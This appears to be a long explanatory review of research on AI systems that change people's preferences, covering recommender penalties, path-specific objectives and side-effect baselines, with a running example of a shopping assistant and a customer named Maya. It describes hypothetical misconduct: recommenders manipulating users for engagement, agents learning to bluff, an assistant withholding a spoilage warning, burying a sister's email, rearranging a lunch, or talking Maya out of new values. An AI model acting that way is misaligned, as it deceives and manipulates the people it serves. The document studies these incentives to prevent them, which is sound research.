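Checking the estimates requires knowing what people truly want, which is information real platforms never have, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The content on their platform is spread evenly around the circle, and users start with preferences near 130°. How consistently users pick what they like depends on where their preferences are, with peaks of $\beta = 1$ at 80° and $\beta = 4$ at 270°. Users at 270° are the most predictable, so a recommender can get the most engagement by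 moving people there, an incentive the researchers built in deliberately.

The rule for how preferences change comes from a 2021 economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their preferences. After seeing a slate, a simulated user forms an expectation about later slates that exaggerates whatever was most common. The expected share of each kind of content is proportional to the cube of its present share, so someone who sees a slate with 60% sensational news and 40% dry journalism comes to expect 77% sensational news. The user then tends to adopt preferences that the feed they expect would satisfy, while giving some weight to their current ones.

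The researchers generated 10,000 ten-step interaction sequences and used 7,500 to train the networks and 2,500 to validate them. In half the sequences, the recommender chose at random among slates dominated by one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of content 80% of the time. The random recommender also shows an even mix, so the data included a lot of behaviour close to the baseline the researchers wanted to estimate. They did this to represent a platform that had previously run something similar. Estimating the baseline would be harder for a platform whose logs all came from a feed designed to maximize engagement.

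They then trained four recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Two were *myopic*, meaning that they maximized only the immediate score, and two maximized the total score over a long horizon. One of each kind had the penalty. In what the paper calls oracle training, the recommenders interacted directly with the simulated users, and the researchers used the true rules of the simulation to work out the preferences. These are the average totals over 1,000 sequences:

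| Value of the chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalized myopic | Penalized long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

### How much the results prove

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users far from their initial preferences and concentrating them in one region of the circle. With a random feed, users would have stayed more spread out and drifted toward the other peak. The items they chose under the long-horizon recommender had almost no value by their initial preferences and negative value by their natural ones. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

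With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a loss of about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, and it leaves engagement lower than with even the unpenalized myopic system. The penalized system's items scored 6.21 by users' initial preferences and 5.28 by their current ones, so to some extent it was serving preferences they used to have.

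The penalized system's higher sum is partly to be expected, because Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximize that sum, with the same equal weights, and trained the unpenalized system only on engagement. The result shows that the training worked and how much engagement was lost, but not that the sum measures what is good for people. If the researchers had added a fourth term for closeness to some arbitrary point on the circle, training would probably have increased that closeness too. In their plots, the penalized system also keeps users closer to their initial and natural preferences, but it was trained to do that too. An independent test might be to ask users whether they are glad to have changed as they did, but the simulated users in this study have no such attitudes to report.

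The comparison between the two unpenalized recommenders is more informative, because neither was trained on the summed metric. The long-horizon system got more engagement but scored 35% lower on the sum. Designers can therefore use the sum to catch a policy they would choose if they looked only at engagement. But this result comes from a simulation that rewards manipulating people, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that not every real setting will do so.

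A real platform would have to rely on the learned networks throughout. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon recommenders on users simulated by the networks, and then scored the results by the true rules, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, so the penalty still worked. But the networks' estimate for the unpenalized system was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Most of the error came from the natural-preference term: the items' estimated value by natural preferences was 1.48, but the true value was −1.83. This error made the system that most needed a warning look safer than it was. The penalized system still ranked higher because the gap between the two was so large, but an error of this size could reverse the ranking of two more similar policies.

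The assumed choice model is another possible source of error. The networks still predicted preferences well when it was somewhat wrong, but did worse when it was more wrong. A bad choice model also predicts clicks badly, which designers can see in real data, so they have some means of improving it. But one choice model may not suit everybody. *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) compared simulated film choices with what people watched of their own accord, and concluded that using a single model for all users has serious limitations. Users in the 2022 simulation must also pick something from every slate and can't close the app, although Carroll and colleagues note that adding this option would be straightforward.

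### Why facts do not fit the simulation

The simulated users have beliefs only about what content they will see next. Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to depend on beliefs about the world as well. Their method allows for this in principle, because the hidden state could include any belief, but they say it might need far more data, and more varied data. Leaving out beliefs about the world may be a tolerable simplification for a video feed, but an assistant's disclosures work by changing those beliefs.

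The recommender in the simulation never tells users facts. A slate changes their preferences only by changing what they expect to be offered. If Maya's preferences worked this way, she might stop wanting meat because she expected to see mostly vegetable boxes, but learning how the farm keeps its animals would have no effect on her.

The engagement formula also gives each item a fixed vector, so, like a DR-MDP, it can treat a person's response to an ordinary fact as a change of taste. If the assistant warns Maya about the broken refrigeration in the van and she switches to vegetables, the network infers that she has lost her taste for meat. The penalty makes this worse. If she would not have found out otherwise, her initial and natural preferences both rate the meat box at 10 and the vegetable box at 6. With equal weights, the penalized objective gives the assistant 18 for the warning, because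 all three versions of Maya rate the vegetables at 6, and 30 for keeping quiet and letting her order the meat. The assistant therefore scores higher for letting her order spoiled meat, even though no value-changing fact is involved. Listing fresh and spoiled meat as separate items would help here too, but only if the designers had anticipated that meat could spoil in the van.

Data on the effects of disclosures is also harder to get. Horror films appear in a platform's logs millions of times, which provides plenty of evidence about how people respond to them, but a particular fact about a particular farm may come up in only a few conversations. The fact's effect also depends on whether the person already knows it, and hearing it twice usually adds little. Two customers with identical order histories might react in opposite ways to the same sentence because one of them saw a documentary last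 year, and a network trained only on slates and choices cannot distinguish them.

### Attempts since 2022

Researchers have since developed several parts of this approach, but apparently nobody has published a test of the whole method on real users or trained a language-model assistant with its penalty. Carroll and colleagues turned to theory in 2024. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that most research on how recommenders and users affect each other still relies on simulation because platforms restrict experiments, and the experiments are short and rarely reproducible. Their own simulation starts from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. The simulated shoppers sometimes ignore the recommender and choose from products they already know about, which is closer to having no recommender than a random slate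 is. But the simulation measures the variety of purchases, not how preferences depart from a natural path.

Companies can run the necessary experiments. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week test at Netflix that randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each and made a different category of title more prominent for each group. The 2022 method would need random variation on this scale to estimate a baseline well. The Netflix researchers measured how recommendations affect what people choose, but not whether people want different things afterwards. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) comes closer to separating beliefs from wants. It reports an experiment on the film site MovieLens in which researchers varied recommendations at random and asked users, before they watched a film, how good they thought it was. With these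 answers, an analyst can begin to distinguish someone who has learned that a film is good from someone whose taste has changed.

Recommenders on live platforms keep learning while people's behaviour changes, a difficulty that the 2022 simulation avoided. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a campaign intended to promote social good. The platform's recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. Researchers who trained a user model on the platform's logs from that period could easily mistake the campaign's effects for people's own tastes.

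Other researchers write the rules of preference change by hand instead of learning them from data. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) takes its rules from psychology, including the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. It uses random selection as one of its baselines. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) assumes that users drift toward whatever the system recommends, and finds that algorithms that mostly repeat what has worked, rather than experiment, can polarize users' preferences. Hand-written rules are easier to analyse than a neural network, but the natural path then depends on which psychological theory the researcher picked.

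Language models may make it possible to simulate users who know something about the world. In one test, *SimUSER* (2025) used a language model to simulate 50 viewers and showed them only action and horror films. The viewers rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. Ratings for the overexposed genres tended to rise, particularly after 20 pages, and ratings for very different genres generally fell. Researchers could also tell a simulated viewer a fact and see what it chooses next, which is impossible with the simulated users of 2022. A real person might not react in the same way, and *SimUSER* calls for further validation even of the exposure effect.

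Some later work changes what the penalty applies to. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) looks for policies that balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content, while allowing users' interests to change. This removes the need to estimate a natural path, but someone has to decide what counts as harmful. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who apply the penalty themselves, by clicking less often whenever their opinions have moved too far from where they began. If the recommendations and the opinions of a user's friends are both far enough from the user's original opinion, the probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. This rule protects people from manipulation, but it would make them equally resistant to good arguments.

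The closest extension to AI systems in general is Kanwal and Tran's proposal to limit how far a system may move people's preferences from a reference path. It represents people's beliefs about the world separately from their preferences, whereas the simulated users of 2022 had beliefs only about upcoming content. It also requires that factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences not be expected to grow. This requirement does not cover moral disagreements. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier finding that students' preferences about education rest partly on inaccurate folk theories and change when someone corrects those theories.

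Separating beliefs from preferences would solve the problem of the van, since a warning about refrigeration would make Maya's beliefs more accurate and leave her preferences alone. The farm is a harder case because telling her about it may correct a mistaken belief but also uses up some of the assistant's allowance for changing her preferences. Keeping quiet satisfies both rules, because her existing error doesn't grow. Kanwal and Tran say that a system may help reduce errors where it has reliable evidence, but their formal rule doesn't require it, and they don't specify the size of the allowance. They haven't tested the proposal experimentally.

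*Deflecting the Value Compass* measures induced shifts in conversations with real people but doesn't penalize them. The researchers randomly assigned 200 adults either to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed text compiled from the same three models' answers. In each of three phases, participants read about someone's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. The conversation or text came in the second phase. Talking with a model temporarily shifted people's reported priorities toward a more personal focus. However, the fixed text isn't the baseline needed to judge a disclosure, because any fact that appeared in both the text and the conversations would have affected both groups, and its effect would largely cancel out of the comparison.

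## Removing the motive to change preferences instead of penalizing the change

Designers can also use a natural baseline without penalizing departures from it. They can calculate the system's score as if the person's preferences had followed the baseline, whatever the system did. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed this method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. A *path-specific objective* counts an action's effects along some causal paths and ignores its effects along the others, in this case those that run through the person's preferences.

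A system trained this way can still change what people want, but it has no motive to, in the sense that doing so doesn't raise its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already pointed out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They thought the first was often preferable, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. A fact about a farm is evidence, so the method looks promising for Maya's assistant.

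### Delicate and stable

Farquhar and colleagues call state delicate if it is both *subtle*, meaning hard to write a goal for, and *manipulable*, meaning easy to harm on purpose. Maya's values are subtle because there may be no correct ranking of ways to feel about meat, and because she might not trust a software company to write one down. A share price can also be subtle, because the law may forbid the designers of a trading program to reward the program for moving the price, even if they know exactly which price they want.

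Removing the motive to influence something delicate is only safe if that thing is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others push them in many directions. They admit that stability is hard to prove, though a single counterexample can disprove it.

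### Scoring the assistant as if Maya's values had not changed

Suppose the assistant's score is Maya's satisfaction with the box she gets. Each arrow below runs from a cause to an effect.

```
message ───> beliefs ─────────> satisfaction
   │            │                    ^
   └────────────┴───> values ────────┘
```

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, describe a test for whether the assistant has a motive to control her values. The test splits the assistant's message into two copies, one that affects only her values and one that affects everything else. If changing the first copy alone would change the score, the assistant has an *instrumental control incentive* over her values. In the farm example, the best policy is to keep quiet. If the first copy disclosed the fact while the second stayed silent, the score would fall from 10 to 7, so the assistant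 has an incentive to control her values, in this case by keeping them from changing.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a criterion that designers can read off the diagram. Such an incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the score. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to show that its training method leaves an agent with no incentive to control later states. A path-specific objective breaks the chain by cutting every arrow into Maya's values and filling in natural ones:

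```
message ───> beliefs ─────────> satisfaction
                                     ^
        natural values ──────────────┘
```

Let $Z_a$ be the values Maya would have after message $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the values she would have after some default action $\bar a$, such as silence. Ordinary training maximizes $\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)]$, while path-specific training maximizes $\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$. The second expression combines two worlds, taking the message from the one where the assistant sent it and Maya's values from the one where it took the default action. This leaves the message's effect on her values out of the calculation, but the message can still change them in the real world.

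The idea predates its name. Taylor's 2016 post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* tried to formalize an AI that maximizes its reward signal while ignoring any effect it has through the source code that determines the signal, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the code. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to a feed that chooses posts by predicting what users would have clicked on if their opinions hadn't changed.

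The method's effect on Maya's assistant depends on which parts of her mind the designers treat as delicate. The table gives its score for the farm and for the van, whose refrigeration is broken, though Maya assumes it works.

| The assistant's choice | Ordinary score | Her values held at today's | Her values and beliefs both held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her about the farm | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep quiet about the farm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
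| Warn her about the van | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Keep quiet about the van | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only Maya's values are held fixed, the assistant has a good reason to warn her about the van and no reason to reveal or hide the facts about the farm. This is better than the penalized objective, which rewarded the assistant for letting her order spoiled meat. But if the designers treat her beliefs as delicate too, the assistant earns nothing for the warning, because its reward is calculated as if Maya never heard it. The designers therefore have to separate beliefs from values before training starts, and Farquhar and colleagues list drawing such boundaries and deciding which side is delicate among the unsolved difficulties.

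### Three ways to fill in the natural values

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the natural values. With any of them, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the agent will again have a motive to change the person's preferences.

| Method | Values used in the score | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those the person would develop under a trusted default policy | Designers can simulate the person and the policy well enough |
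| State baseline | Those that a rule predicts from the person's present state | Designers know how such values usually change |
| Fixed state | Those the person has now, or had at the start | Designers can record them and expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and the other two to be heuristics. The table of Maya's scores used a fixed state. Suppose the designers instead use a policy baseline with no assistant as the default, and Maya has a one-in-five chance of seeing the documentary about the farm before she orders. The Maya in the calculation then has her old values with probability 0.8 and her new ones with probability 0.2. She picks her own box, so her expected satisfaction is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, whether or not the assistant mentions the farm.

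Adding these numbers assumes that her two sets of values share a scale. That assumption is harmless here, because if her new values were ten times larger, both options would score 22 and still tie. The scale does matter if the assistant orders for her. On the original scale, meat has the higher expected score, 8.4 to 6.2, but multiplying the new values by ten puts vegetables ahead, 18.8 to 12.

An agent that plans as if a state were fixed can still respond when that state changes. In a small test, Farquhar and colleagues had an agent try to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long route earned a reward of 1 and the short route earned 10, but a person blocked the short route, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent did this. The path-specific agent scored every plan as if the person would stay on the path, so it saw no benefit in pushing them and took the long route.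 But if the person ended up in the river for some other reason, including an accidental shove, it took the short route.

Similarly, if Maya saw the documentary, her assistant would start helping her find good vegetables. It would do the same if its own careless remark had changed her values, and at its next decision it would treat the new values as the ones to hold fixed. Small accidental shifts could therefore add up over a year, even though the assistant never had a motive to cause them.

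### Why experiments cannot settle the score

No one can observe a Maya who has heard about the farm but has the values she would have had if she hadn't. Carey (2024) raises the same problem in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. We can't observe what a user would have clicked on if their opinions hadn't changed, because real clicks come from the opinions people actually have. He points to Carroll and colleagues' method of inferring preferences from clicks as one way to infer the hypothetical clicks, given certain assumptions.

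Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that even unlimited experiments sometimes cannot identify the effect of $X$ on $Y$ along some paths with the others blocked. This happens when, for some variable $W$, an unblocked path leads from $X$ to $W$, and both an unblocked and a blocked path lead from $W$ to $Y$. If the model has no hidden common causes, this is the only obstacle to identifying the effect.

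Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and by leading to antibiotics, so blocking only the second route makes the effect unidentifiable. The corresponding effect for painkillers is identifiable, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

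Statisticians call a variable like pneumonia here a *recanting witness*. Maya's belief about the farm is another if the fact also has practical consequences, for example if the crowded conditions make the meat tougher. Her belief should then count when it helps her avoid tough meat, but not when it changes her values.

Suppose researchers have an assistant tell some customers about the farm and not others, and 60% of the first group and 20% of the second end up believing that conditions there are bad. The path-specific score pairs each customer's belief after being told with the values they would have had if they hadn't been told, so it may depend on how many customers would believe it in both situations. That share could be 20% if everyone who would find out alone would also believe the assistant, or zero if those people distrust the assistant. The experiment's results are consistent with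 both figures because no customer was in both groups.

Recommenders have this problem after the first step even if beliefs play no part. A good video today makes someone more likely to return tomorrow, which raises the score directly. But what they watch tomorrow also changes their preferences, and the objective is supposed to ignore that change. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects they need, except for effects within one step. Extra assumptions can make up for this. For example, if belief in one situation were independent of belief in the other, the overlap among Maya's fellow customers would be 12%. A programmer can build that independence into a simulation, but real customers who are credulous in one situation are probably credulous in the other.

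Statisticians are still working on the problem. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) identifies a related effect by assuming that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) treats a recanting witness as a general obstacle unless researchers add restrictions.

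Farquhar and colleagues have a partial answer. A wrong estimate of the natural values may lead a system to serve people badly, but it can't give the system a motive to change their preferences as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the system's actions. A penalty on induced shifts lacks this protection because it is only as good as the estimate.

Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, doubt that the motive fully disappears when a system has to learn from data. They imagine a mobile game that earns money from weapon sales. The game can match a new player against an expert with a plain sword or one with an expensive, flashy mace that is no better. Seeing the mace in use makes the player overrate it, and also teaches them how to use one. The designers tell the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of weapons hadn't changed. But the system has no data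 on players who learned about maces and kept their old ranking, so it may attribute the purchases to the player's new knowledge and keep promoting the mace.

Maya's assistant could make the same mistake. If nearly every customer who hears about the farm also changes their values, the assistant might infer that the belief alone makes people order vegetables. It would then predict that Maya would order vegetables if she were informed but kept her old values, for a score of 6. The score is 10 if she is uninformed, so the assistant would again have a reason to keep quiet. Data from the few customers who heard the fact and kept ordering meat could correct the error, but those customers may be unusual, and the assistant would be generalizing from them to everyone else.

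In reply, researchers behind the framework agreed that an agent with no control incentive may still influence something as a side effect, and they adopted the word "instrumental" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than side effects, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

### Preference drift on a simulated platform

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on a simulated platform that Krueger and colleagues had built. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks learn to predict which articles users will click on. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever the platform shows them.

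The networks' ordinary training only improves their immediate predictions. The motive to change users comes from a second process, which runs every ten steps and replaces the worst-performing networks with copies of the best. A network that has made its users more predictable performs better, so it is more likely to be copied. Krueger and colleagues had found this effect in simpler tests. In one, a system had to predict two random numbers, and a deliberately bad guess about one of them would make the other easier to predict later. Systems given only ordinary training usually didn't make the bad guess, but adding the copying process could lead them to make it.

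Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a platform may earn loyalty by serving people well. They changed only the score used for copying, calculating it with natural preferences instead of actual ones. They tried all three methods. The fixed state was the users' initial preferences, the state baseline assumed that each user would like their favourite topic slightly more at every step, and the policy baseline simulated a recommender that picked articles uniformly at random.

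Over 2,000 steps and 100 repetitions, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. None meaningfully reduced accuracy or changed how loyalty developed, and each added less than 15% to the training time. An earlier remedy from Krueger and colleagues, which moves the networks between groups of users so that they aren't rewarded for changes they cause, looked effective at first but led to more drift in the end.

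Preferences still drifted under every method, because users on this platform like whatever they see more of. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favourite topics, which strengthens those tastes even when it has no motive to change them. Even a random recommender caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the platform isn't stable, so removing the motive is not enough to make it safe.

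The drift under random recommendations also makes it harder to call the resulting preferences natural. Suppose each article adds one unit of interest in its topic, and someone starts with nine units of interest in cookery and one in football. After five random articles on each, they have fourteen and six, and cookery's share has fallen from 90% to 70%. Nobody intended this change, but it wouldn't have happened if the person had closed the app.

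A drifting baseline is less of a problem for a path-specific objective than for a penalty. To remove the motive, the filled-in preferences only need to be independent of the system's actions, as preferences from a random feed are. A penalty also uses the random feed to define what people's preferences should be, so it would count this person's undisturbed 90% as a deviation.

### What an assistant without the motive would disclose

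An assistant trained this way may tell Maya about the farm. Telling her would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition, and the influence could be large, but the path-specific score is the same whether or not her values change. Some other factor must then determine whether the assistant mentions the farm. It might do so because she asked or because its training rewards thorough answers, or it might leave the farm out because its training rewards short ones.

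This shifts the focus from how much a disclosure changed someone to why the assistant chose it. Suppose the assistant's operator earns a commission on vegetable boxes, which adds 5 to the score whenever a customer orders one. Under ordinary training, telling Maya about the farm now scores 12 and keeping quiet scores 10, so the assistant tells her because of the commission. Under the path-specific objective, the score is calculated as if Maya kept her old values and ordered meat either way, so the commission gives the assistant no reason to mention the farm. The statement about the farm is true in both cases, and a test based only on the statement or its effect on Maya could not distinguish them.

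Carey describes a related test of intent, which asks whether an agent would have chosen differently if the effect had been guaranteed anyway. If Maya were certain to adopt her new values, the assistant working for commission would have no need to mention the farm, but an assistant that was only answering her question would still answer it.

The operator may still have a motive to change preferences after removing it from the assistant's training. If the operator tests five versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the happiest customers, it repeats the copying process from the simulated platform. A version that happens to keep people like Maya uninformed would have an advantage, even if nothing in its training rewarded silence. The operator would have to apply the path-specific score when choosing between versions too.

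The method also allows harmful side effects. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might ask how many calories are in a meal, and an accurate, complete answer could revive a wish to eat less. The assistant has no motive to cause this, and its score doesn't fall when it happens. Carey's thesis has a separate term, *impact incentive*, for an agent's tendency to influence something whether or not doing so improves its score. Path-specific objectives don't remove impact incentives.

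How often such harm occurs depends on whether people's values stay stable when an assistant picks facts for other reasons, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Farquhar and colleagues describe how a recommender could unintentionally radicalize someone if the content that most interests them is also the content that would radicalize them. Choosing disclosures by relevance may have a similar effect. The most relevant fact about a meat box could easily be the one most likely to put Maya off meat, so an assistant that always chose the most relevant fact would change people's values regularly and in a consistent direction. Farquhar and colleagues' argument that political beliefs are stable also relies on people hearing from many sides, which is less true of someone who gets most of their facts from one assistant. Kanwal and Tran's limit on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences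 would catch some of these cases because it applies regardless of motive, but it would also restrict an honest answer to Maya's question.

The method also doesn't help an assistant choose between facts that affect only a person's values. Suppose the assistant knows twenty such facts about the supplier, including how the farm treats its animals and how the owner votes. Disclosing any of them scores 10, the same as saying nothing. Maya might be glad to learn the first and resent being told the second, but the objective leaves out the path through which either would matter.

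*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) examines what happens when an agent's only job is to inform someone. In the first game, a player who may be weak or strong can defend or retreat, and an opponent sees the move before deciding whether to attack. Weak players learned to bluff under ordinary training. When the researchers cut the path from the player's move to the opponent's decision, the bluffing stopped, because the player's objective then included only the direct payoff of its move.

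In the second game, one agent sees a number and reports it to another, who bets on it. The first agent's score depends only on the bet. It usually scores when the bet is right, but occasionally it can gain more by misleading the other agent. With the path through the bet cut, its reports couldn't affect its score, so true and false reports were equally good and it learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues got honest reports by a different method, which starts from a policy known to be safe and accepts a better-scoring one only if it passes a check for deception. That check can reject a lie about the number, but every fact that Maya's assistant might disclose is true, so there would be no such lie to reject.

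## How a baseline can reward the wrong behaviour

A penalty for changing someone's preferences can give an assistant incentives its designers didn't intend. Researchers identified several of these incentives in a simpler setting, where the thing to protect is a vase or a dish of sushi instead of a person's values. They were studying *side effects*, the unnecessary damage a machine does while pursuing its goal. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed that a badly chosen baseline can lead an agent to interfere with other people or undo its own good work.

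### Charging an agent for its side effects

Suppose one robot has to cross a room quickly, with a vase standing on the shortest route, and another has to make an omelette. Both would break something by default. The first can avoid it by taking a little longer, but the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a flat ban on irreversible changes would stop it from doing its job. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the ordinary reward at every step:

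$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking into the vase but not the reward for the omelette. Conversations have both kinds of task. If Maya asks how the farm treats its animals, the assistant can't answer fully without risking a change in her values, but it can tell her which box is cheaper without that risk.

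The paper compares three baselines. The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step and then done nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties built on each of these in small grid worlds. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. For each penalty, they tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that best served the designers' true aims, which the agent could not observe. They also used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Real designers have neither advantage, so the failures in these tests are stronger evidence than the successes.

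### Shielding a person from other people

In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Without any penalty, it left the sushi alone most of the time and scored 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the unsafe one. With a starting-state baseline, it scored 0 under two of the paper's three measures of distance. The customer can't put an eaten dish back on the belt, so the penalty counts the meal as damage, and the agent prevents it by knocking the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. It did not occur with either inaction baseline, because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too.

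The third distance measure checks only whether the agent can return to the starting state. The agent never can when the belt is moving, so the penalty stayed at its maximum of 1 whatever the agent did. The agent didn't interfere, but only because the penalty had no effect on its choices.

A starting-state baseline penalizes the assistant for every departure from Maya's present values, whoever causes it. Suppose her sister emails her a long argument against eating meat. An assistant that sorts Maya's inbox could lower its expected penalty by filing the email under "low priority", or by summarizing it as some family news and a few cooking links. If it had access to her calendar, it could also lower the penalty by finding a reason to move her lunch with her sister.

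Carroll and colleagues describe a similar incentive in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In their version, a human player can put onions in pots or carry finished soups to the counter, and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Suppose the player initially cares only about carrying soups, and putting a single onion in a pot would move them halfway to caring only about onions. A robot scored by the player's initial preferences then has an incentive to stop the player from adding the onion, even when it would help the team score more points. The robot has this incentive even though its objective includes no penalty for changing the player's preferences.

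### Telling someone and then talking them out of it

In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for lifting it off. With an inaction baseline, the rescue counts as a side effect, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The penalty continues as long as the vase survives. Under several of the penalties, the agent learned to lift the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

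An assistant could do the same with a fact. Suppose it earns 5 points for answering Maya's question about the farm, and loses 1 for every week in which her values differ from those she would have had without the answer. If the answer changes her values for a year, the assistant scores −47, so it would do better to dodge the question and score 0. It would do better still to answer and then spend two weeks talking her out of her new values, which would give it a score of 3. It could do this without telling her anything false, perhaps by pointing out that other farms are no better and sending her recipes for short ribs.

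Other people's reactions also count as departures from the baseline. If Maya would ring her sister after hearing about the farm, the call counts, because in the baseline she hears nothing and has no reason to ring. An inaction baseline therefore gives the assistant a reason to discourage a conversation that its own answer prompted, though it gives no reason to hide an email that her sister would have sent anyway.

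The measure of distance can weaken these incentives. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the same experiments, attributes interference and offsetting to the baseline but adds that the measure acts as a filter on the baseline's properties. The agent did not put the vase back when the penalty covered only losses it could never reverse. Lifting a vase off a belt is easy to reverse, so it brought no penalty that the agent could remove by putting the vase back. The distance formula in the 2022 recommender research lacks this protection. It compares people with the random-feed path at every step, even when their preferences could easily change back, so a recommender that has shifted someone's preferences may gain by shifting them back.

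The crudest measure, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, has another fault. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, *relative reachability*, averages the loss over every possible state:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big),$$

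where $R(x; y)$ is how easily the agent can reach state $y$ from state $x$. Two vases, each intact or broken, give four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of the states permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for 3/4. The crude measure charges 1 in both cases. People can't unlearn facts at will, so an assistant under the crude measure could pay the full price for the first fact that changed Maya's values and nothing for the next twenty.

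Offsetting can also be right. Suppose the assistant had exaggerated how badly the farm treats its animals. An honest correction would bring Maya's values back toward the baseline, but so might a campaign to make her stop caring about something true. An inaction baseline rewards both, because the penalty depends only on where her values end up.

### A baseline that starts again every turn

With a stepwise baseline, the agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase, at the same step as it earns the reward. At the next step, the baseline already includes the rescued vase, so putting it back would not reduce the agent's penalty. This baseline prevented both interference and offsetting in the tests.

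In its simple form, however, it misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the penalty is zero. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the vase being on the belt. To detect the damage, designers have to simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first. Krakovna and colleagues call these simulations *inaction rollouts* and compare the two futures at every later step, giving less weight to distant steps. An earlier method compared them at a single later step and missed anything that happened after it.

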